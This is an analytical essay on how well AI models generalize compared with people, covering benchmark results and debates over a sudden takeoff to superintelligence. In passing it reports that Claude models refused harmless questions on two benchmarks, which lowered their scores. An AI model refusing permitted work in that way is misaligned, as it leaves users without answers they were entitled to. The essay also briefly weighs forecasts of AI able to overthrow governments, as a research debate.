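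The result agrees with the human experiments on rotated cursors, where varied practice also helped people with a new case. But infants' paths resemble soccer players' movements more than circles or squares do, so some of the advantage may come from similarity to the test rather than from variety. The robots were also simulated, and adjusting 25 settings is much simpler than training a modern neural network to handle objects.

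The same idea implies that the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of how much useful data a robot arm has. A robot would learn very little about which details matter from a thousand recordings of one cup on one table. Recordings with different cups, tables and lighting would make it harder for the robot to rely on an incidental cue, just as random coin positions did for the agent in CoinRun.

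### Learning to use a robot arm

Patel says that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid by remote control "within hours", while AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines despite millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. If this is right, the comparison is particularly useful because the person has to work through the robot's own cameras and motors, so the equipment can't explain why the AI fails at a task the person can do.

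Patel gives no measured learning times, but the cursor experiments make the estimate plausible for the simplest part of the job, learning how hand movements relate to what appears on the screen. People corrected for most of a 30° rotation in about three minutes, though only near the practised direction. Even if a robot's camera distorted movement in several ways and each took far longer to learn, a few hours might be enough. A real arm may also respond late, bend differently from a human arm and give no sense of touch, and these experiments didn't test how long people take to adapt to those differences.

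The comparison also gives the person a large head start. Someone who sits down at the controls already knows what a cup is, that it will spill if it tips over, and what "clear the table" means, so only the arm is new. An AI system that learns from demonstrations may have to learn about the cup, the table and the arm at the same time. A fairer comparison would use a robot system that has already learned the task with one arm, and count how much practice it needs with another. Infants who have just begun to walk suggest that a change of body can be hard for people too, although an adult at a control desk, unlike an infant, can think about the problem.

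Sensing probably explains little of the difference if a person can do the job through the same cameras. Model size may explain more, since a robot that has to react quickly can't always use the largest model available. Much of the rest seems to come from a lack of varied data about ordinary objects and places, which people collect for free over years of daily life.

People still have a real advantage in how quickly they turn general experience into a new physical skill. A 16-year-old who has never controlled a car needs only about six hours to handle one reasonably well. Some of this speed comes from having deliberately learned many other skills, just as people in Braun's experiment learned new rotations faster after practising others. In familiar cities, however, more data has been enough to make machines safer drivers than people, even though people still learn new physical skills faster.

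## Is the gap narrowing as models grow?

Higher scores on unfamiliar tasks don't by themselves show that models are catching up with people at generalizing. Suppose a model improves from 60% to 80% in familiar conditions and from 40% to 60% in unfamiliar ones. It has become more capable, but it still loses 20 points when conditions change. The gap narrows only if that loss shrinks compared with people's:

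$$\text{gap} = (F_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{model}}) - (F_{\text{people}} - U_{\text{people}}),$$

where $F$ is accuracy in familiar conditions and $U$ is accuracy in unfamiliar ones. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the model's part of this formula as a standard measure. If people lose 5 points, the gap is 15 points both before and after the improvement. If the model had reached 80% and 70%, the gap would have fallen to 5.

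A weak model can lose only a few points even when it loses most of its correct answers. A fall from 10% to 2%, for example, is only 8 points but four-fifths of the model's successes. The clearest evidence therefore comes from cases where the score on familiar problems stays the same as models grow. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems whose words had been split into unusual pieces. As the Qwen3 model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, its score on normal text stayed at 44–45, but the share of that score it lost on the oddly split text fell from 21% to 16%.

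### How new data can imitate narrowing

Developers can also shrink the loss by training on the unfamiliar cases, which makes them familiar. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and two sisters. The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4's accuracy on this simple problem ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100% depending on which small numbers the researchers used. It had no such trouble with similar questions that used the same arithmetic and family relations.

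The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model on problems of this kind, and its performance went from zero to strong regardless of the numbers used in the problems. Someone who saw only the scores before and after fine-tuning might conclude that the model had learned to generalize.

Fresh private questions keep developers from training on the test itself, though not on similar questions, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles.

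### A test of easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured what they call the reliability floor: how often a model is right every time across repeated tries and close variants of an easy question. Google published the test in November 2026. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. Write questions that each test one basic skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Keep a question only if it is simple, needs no expertise and would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.
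2. Write close variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each variant had to cause at least one failure in a panel of seven models. This gave 315 families of questions.
3. Give the original question in each family to four people, and keep the family if at least three of them solve it. This left 251.
4. Remove families with ambiguous or faulty questions, which left 136, and cut each family to four questions.

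The final test has 544 questions, of which 316 include an image. Google keeps 432 of them private. Eighteen models tried each question six times without tools. If a model got question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its strict score for the family is the chance that four tries at each question, drawn at random from the six, would all be right:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

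This is very demanding. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores only 5/15, or a third.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors were independent, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right would be

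$$0.978^{16} \approx 70\%.$$

Its errors must therefore cluster on certain questions. If it always failed the same 2.2% of questions, never failed the others, and had at most one of those questions in each family of four, it would fail 4 × 2.2% = 8.8% of families and score 91.2%, which is close to its actual score.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the best ones nearly always got at least one of the 16 answers in a family right. This is weak evidence, because the 16 answers are spread over four different questions, and a model could get one question right while always failing the other three. With four tries at the same question, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer, barely higher than with one try. It apparently fails about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, so most of its remaining errors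 come from those few questions rather than from inconsistency. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Visual errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Another AI model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

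### Are people more reliable?

People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single try, although their scores also include the variants.

Nobody gave people the strict test. If a person's errors were independent, a 90.8% success rate per try would give only about a 21% chance of getting all 16 tries right. The strict score would be about 91% if each person instead always solved some families and always failed the others. The true score is probably in between, so people could score above or below the best models.

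The selection of questions also favours people. At least one model had to get each original question wrong, and at least three of the four people had to get it right, so the human score could not have fallen below 75%. Before the researchers removed the questions people found hard, people scored 80.3% on all 315 original questions.

The variants, too, had to be questions that a model got wrong, but the researchers did not require that a person could solve them. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three questions. The researchers checked that variant for ambiguity, but it might also be hard for people.

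The test is better evidence that people and models find different things difficult. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The human and model scores come from somewhat different sets of questions, and the researchers chose all the questions to make models fail, so the correlation may not hold for everyday tasks.

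### Do newer and larger models do better?

The table compares successive models at their highest reasoning effort. It leaves out the models used to select the questions, such as GPT-5.5, because a test built around their mistakes would exaggerate how much later models have improved.

| Models, from older to newer | Single try | Every try and variant |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 87.2% → 96.8% → 97.8% | 54.2% → 83.4% → 92.4% |
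| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 81.3% → 91.2% | 47.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | 85.7% → 93.4% | 49.7% → 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.8% → 87.1% | 44.7% → 56.8% |

The reliability floor is clearly rising. But from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, reliability improved roughly in proportion to accuracy, with single-try errors and strict failures both falling to about a sixth of their earlier level. The test also can't show whether models lose less performance when conditions change, because the original questions were as new to the models as the variants and so provide no familiar baseline.

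Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same company. The small GPT-6 Luna had a strict score of 25.6%, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon by 85.8% to 80.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the larger Opus 5.5 by 67.6% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues attribute Opus's lower score largely to its refusal of harmless questions, but Sonnet would still lead by 70.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

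Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, are less optimistic. They tested 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose a lot, but reliability improved only moderately on customer service tasks and barely on research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Their measure of consistency explains some of the difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, so a model that always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model can become less consistent by getting better, whereas on the exam a question that it always fails counts against it. But Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models still did worse when the same instructions were worded differently, and that the latest models had improved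 only modestly.

### Questions that only look familiar

In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of an altered question or accepted a false premise. Other studies of this error do have a baseline, because they compare models' answers to well-known puzzles with their answers to altered versions.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. The researchers tested 100 people and nine models, with the models' extended reasoning turned off:

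| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

Google's newer model lost far less accuracy on the altered riddles than its older one, but OpenAI's did not, and Anthropic's larger model did much worse than its smaller one. Memorization seems to be part of the reason, since the better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and only Claude usually got the altered versions wrong. A model can evidently memorize a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly.

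The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had no memorized answer to resist. Some of the altered riddles are also strange questions to ask unless there is a trick, such as how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *CounterCount* by using animals and objects whose usual number of parts everyone knows. They edited pictures to change that number, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. People's accuracy fell only from 98.9% on normal pictures to 97.5% on edited ones. The average for 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and in 77% of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual number. Each human answer was a majority vote among 25 people, so an individual would probably do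 somewhat worse, but that could hardly explain the 48-point gap on edited pictures. This is among the best evidence that people still generalize better in at least one respect.

A year earlier, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reported that five models averaged 25% when asked whether altered animals had the normal number of legs. The questions and models differ too much for the rise from 25% to 49.5% to count as a trend.

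Altered text seems to be a smaller problem for the best models when they can reason. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing two problems together, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some openly available models lost about half of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. GPT-5.4 used its highest reasoning setting in this test, but had no extended reasoning when the altered riddles fooled it.

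Models' older weaknesses in school mathematics have also faded. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that irrelevant sentences or one extra clause could cut accuracy sharply. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on 100 of the same problems and found that only GPT-4o-mini collapsed with distracting material. The stronger models also mostly handled new wording and formats. But these problems have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them or on altered versions.

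### Size, data or reasoning?

Researchers can isolate the effect of size by comparing models from one openly available family. Larger models usually cope better with altered problems, but the gains diminish with size and vary with the type of alteration. In *FLUKE* (2025), misspellings in mathematics problems lowered Llama's score by 10 points at 8 billion parameters, but by only 2 points at 70 billion and 405 billion. Added negations lowered its score by 22, 17 and 18 points at the same three sizes. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distracting material affected larger Qwen3 models less, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters were affected almost equally.

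Larger models sometimes do worse with images than smaller ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that laying text over a picture changed 25% of the smallest Qwen3-VL model's answers and 39% of the largest model's. The smallest model may have changed fewer answers partly because it used the picture less. Gemma-3 models also did worse on the *CounterCount* pictures as they grew, although larger models did better in the other open families.

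The effect of model size also depends on the training that follows pretraining. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) measured the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 models could still solve when forced away from their usual path to the answer. With pretraining alone, this share rose from 6% for the smallest model to 59% at 32 billion parameters, then fell to 39% at 72 billion. After further training to follow instructions, the 32-billion-parameter model could still solve 93% and the 72-billion-parameter model 85%.

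The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate, because researchers can vary how much reasoning the same model does. On *Humanity's First Exam*, moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Reasoning also added just 4 points on the edited pictures in *CounterCount*. Longer reasoning can correct a mistake in carrying out a procedure, but it helps little if the model misread the picture.

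Learning to reason can help even without relevant practice. Nezhurina and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a small set of worked solutions to unrelated problems did better on the question about Alice's brother. Their accuracy still varied a lot depending on the numbers in the question.

The effect of data is hardest to measure in commercial models, because companies don't publish what they train on and they change size, data and training methods together from one model to the next. Longer reasoning can't fully explain these models' progress. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 tokens of reasoning per question and had a strict score of 74.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, used about 1,650 tokens and scored 54.2%. The newer model itself is better in some way, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from its size, its data or its training methods.

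## Would a gap in kind mean a sudden jump to general AI?

If people learn in a way that current AI systems can't, someone might discover how people do it and build that ability into AI all at once. Capability could then rise far faster than earlier progress would predict, which forecasters call a discontinuity. Some researchers expect this. Others think the gap means that general AI is a long way off, and others think companies will build general AI without closing the gap.

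### Four premises

The argument for a sudden jump needs four premises:

1. Current systems lack a way of learning that people have.
2. It comes down to a compact idea that a small team could find and quickly put to use.
3. Computers are already powerful enough to run it.
4. Systems without it will not first do most valuable work or most AI research.

If AI isn't missing any part of how humans learn, developers have nothing to add that could cause a sudden jump. If the human way of learning consists of hundreds of separate tricks, developers will find them one by one, and AI will improve a little each time. If it needs computers a thousand times more powerful than today's, progress will depend on how quickly companies can build them.

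The fourth premise matters because the size of a jump depends on how good AI already is when it happens. One way to measure it is in years of ordinary progress:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{level with the new method} - \text{level of existing systems}}{\text{yearly progress of existing systems}}.$$

Suppose existing systems score 50 on some scale of general capability and gain 10 points a year, while the new method would take AI to 120. If someone found it today, AI would make seven years of progress at once. If someone found it in five years, existing systems would already have reached 100, and the jump would be worth only two years of progress. If AI had doubled the pace of research by then, the same jump would be worth one year.

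Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of $0.7^4$, or about 24%. So a person can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The first premise has some support from how quickly people learn new physical skills, although good priors could also explain that.

### Byrnes's case for a jump

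In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a version of all four premises. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence, which here means AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

Byrnes's evidence for a compact idea is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people developed farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. They can also learn different occupations without a new kind of brain for each, whereas companies put a lot of work into adapting AI to a particular industry. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn the job by itself.

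Byrnes's estimates are extreme. He thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes guesses that general AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

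Byrnes expects so little further research because of how he thinks the new system would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the work would go into reaching the level of a skilled human, and more training would then take the system well beyond it. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, while a language model trained on no grammatical text wouldn't.

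The cortex is good evidence that a better way of learning is physically possible, but weaker evidence that developers could get it working quickly. Language models also have a fairly simple core, and making them as good as they are still took years of research. Researchers published the transformer design in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. Byrnes's estimate of one graphics card comes mostly from his views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

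### The gradualist reply

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2008 that progress would be gradual.

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse general AI first. Even that system would transform the economy and military power before the better one arrived. If he is right, the fourth premise is false.

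Gradualists often express this as a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of

$$2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 19\%,$$

which is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. "Slow takeoff", the usual name for this view, is therefore misleading. Astral Codex Ten describes a later model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

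Christiano now forecasts even faster progress. In an interview from 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if developers don't slow down.

Gradualists also ask why nobody has found such a valuable idea already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but says people could have thought of wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin much earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and says a proof might look elegant in hindsight.

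Since then, Levent Alpöge has proved it with Claude. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shortening fits Byrnes's point that a result can be much simpler than the first route to it. But Claude's role in this work counts against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine or a programming library.

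Byrnes's main reply to Christiano is that gradual progress needs a bottleneck. Something would have to let the new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence for years, and he can't see what that would be. Computation and training data have been such bottlenecks for language models. He argues that a brain-like system would need much less of both, so his reply depends on the third premise.

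### Does the gap put general AI far off?

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, accepts that current methods lack something fundamental but concludes that general AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply it. Byrnes also thinks general AI needs a new approach, and he doesn't claim to know when someone will find it. The two differ more in how much they worry about what would happen once someone did.

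*A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast on the forum LessWrong, argues for expecting a long wait for general AI because teaching language models to recognize good ideas has been harder than it looked. Since GPT-3.5 or even GPT-2, that ability had seemed to be nearly all they lacked, and easy to add. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this argument, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer.

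A problem with no obvious route to a solution could be solved next month or in thirty years, so knowing that a gap exists doesn't help much in predicting when general AI will arrive. The conclusion that general AI is far off also needs the fourth premise, because it assumes that existing methods will stall.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejects that assumption, arguing that labs should build on what language models already do well instead of trying to make them learn as people do. For instance, a model can read thousands of pages in minutes, and a company can run many copies of it at once. In many jobs, these strengths could make up for slow learning, but they would help less where the necessary knowledge isn't written down.

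### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives a much shorter forecast than before. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel now expects AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

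One reason is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. The evaluation organization METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. METR's finding is the better evidence, because spending shows how much researchers use AI but not how much it helps.

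The other reason is the progress in mathematics, where models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel argues that AI research suits models even better than mathematics does, because a lab mainly wants to know which training recipe works and can find out by trying it. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

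That reply works well for problems that people have already stated clearly. A lab's choice of which experiments to run on its limited computers is harder to check, because a method that works in a small test may fail in a large one.

Patel still believes in the gap. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, Patel says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. But Patel's view on the fourth premise has changed. Patel now thinks that systems with this weakness can still automate AI research. If so, progress could become extremely fast without anyone first finding a human way of learning.

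### Erdil's dissent

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would speed up progress that much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil questioned what forecasters call a software-only singularity. In it, AI makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months by finding better and better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computers and real-world data.

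A simple model shows why people disagree so much about this. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency makes AI good enough at research to produce $r$ further doublings. One initial doubling then leads to

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

doublings in all, as long as $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is 0.5, that means two doublings, or a fourfold improvement. If $r$ is 0.9, it means ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. At 1 or above, the process continues until it runs into some other limit. A modest disagreement about how much research depends on extra computers can therefore produce completely different forecasts.

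Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident in such an explosion and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still much earlier than the forecast Erdil gave Patel in a 2025 interview, that general AI was another three decades away.

Kokotajlo expects automation to close the gap. Once AI does all the research, he thinks limitations such as inefficient use of data "will melt away relatively quickly". In Byrnes's account, though, someone has to find the better way of learning before AI can do research that well.

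### How much of a sharp rise is real?

ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a sudden jump has happened. With the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

The scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. Because it squares efficiency, a level's score quadruples each time a model halves its moves:

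| Moves compared with the human baseline | Score for the level | Gain from halving the moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 1% | |
| 5 times | 4% | 3 points |
| 2.5 times | 16% | 12 points |
| 1.25 times | 64% | 48 points |

A model that went from using 10 times the human number of moves to using 1.25 times would be 8 times as efficient, but its score would be 64 times as high. ARC Prize's cut-off at five times the baseline would hide early progress even more.

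However, squaring probably explains little of Astra's rise. When leading models understand a game, they play it about as efficiently as people do, so they usually get either almost no marks or almost full marks on a level, with or without squaring.

The order of the levels may matter more. A model that gets stuck misses all the later levels, which also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model has a probability $p$ of completing each level it reaches. If it plays as efficiently as people whenever it succeeds, its average score is

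$$\frac{p + 2p^2 + 3p^3 + 4p^4 + 5p^5}{15}.$$

The score is about 8% when $p = 42\%$ and about 63% when $p = 88\%$. These are close to the real scores for July and September, so the eightfold rise might reflect a model that was about twice as likely to get through each level. That would still be a big improvement for two months, but far less than an eightfold increase in ability.

Scores can jump when the harness or settings change, even if the model stays the same. Astra gained another 37 points from the provider's adapter, and with the standard harness its score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The 55-point rise within the standard harness is therefore the best measure of the change in the model, although some of it may have come from practice on similar games.

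Astra's progress was also uneven, since it still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A sudden jump to general AI should raise scores on many unrelated tests at about the same time, including tests that don't require getting a series of steps right.

### Could weaker learners find the missing method?

In a middle scenario, AI systems that generalize worse than people help discover how people generalize. Byrnes thinks language models will assist the search but not lead it. He adds that he might not care if he were wrong about this, because the dangerous period would begin only once the new method existed.

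His first answer looks weaker than it did in 2025. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Parts of the search are also easy to check. Researchers could train every candidate method on the same small dataset, then test it on kinds of tasks missing from the data.

According to Patel's history of the transformer, many researchers had seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the 2017 paper. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the design two years earlier. AI that knows the whole literature and can run many small experiments might shorten such delays. But Ord's objection is more serious if the missing method requires a question nobody has thought to ask.

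On this path, the discovery would probably cause a smaller jump because AI would already be doing much of the research. Developers could also combine a half-working version of the new method with a language model. A model that learned a customer's preferences slightly faster would be worth selling, so the method could spread before it was complete.

Byrnes replies that intermediate stages wouldn't make much difference. Even after five years of mediocre general AI, he expects the next step to be large enough to overwhelm everything before it. This depends on how far the new method could go. If it could reach 1,000 in the earlier example instead of 120, the jump would still equal 90 years of progress after existing systems had reached 100. But if better versions of existing systems could get most of the way there, the new method would add little.

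### What would favour each view?

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A compact idea will cause a jump | A small team's system learns many unrelated skills quickly on cheap hardware, then goes from obscure to expert within two years | Better ways of learning arrive in many partial versions, and each one is useful |
| Progress will be continuous, even if fast | AI greatly speeds up economic growth before superintelligence exists | Superintelligence appears while the economy is growing normally |
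| General AI is far off | Results on paid work level off while mathematics keeps improving | AI learns unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as new employees do |
| Automated research will cause an explosion | Labs make much faster progress without more computers | AI does most of the research, but progress still depends on adding computers |

Some forecasts are specific enough to check soon. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating thousands of commercial games would be better evidence of generalization than succeeding on ARC-AGI-3, provided developers hadn't trained the model on those games.

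Byrnes's view is harder to test, because he expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so a few years without impressive results from it would hardly count against him. He also predicts that systems based on language models will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help, so a system that did this would count against his view. A small system that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager, with comparable earlier experience, would be strong evidence for his first three premises.
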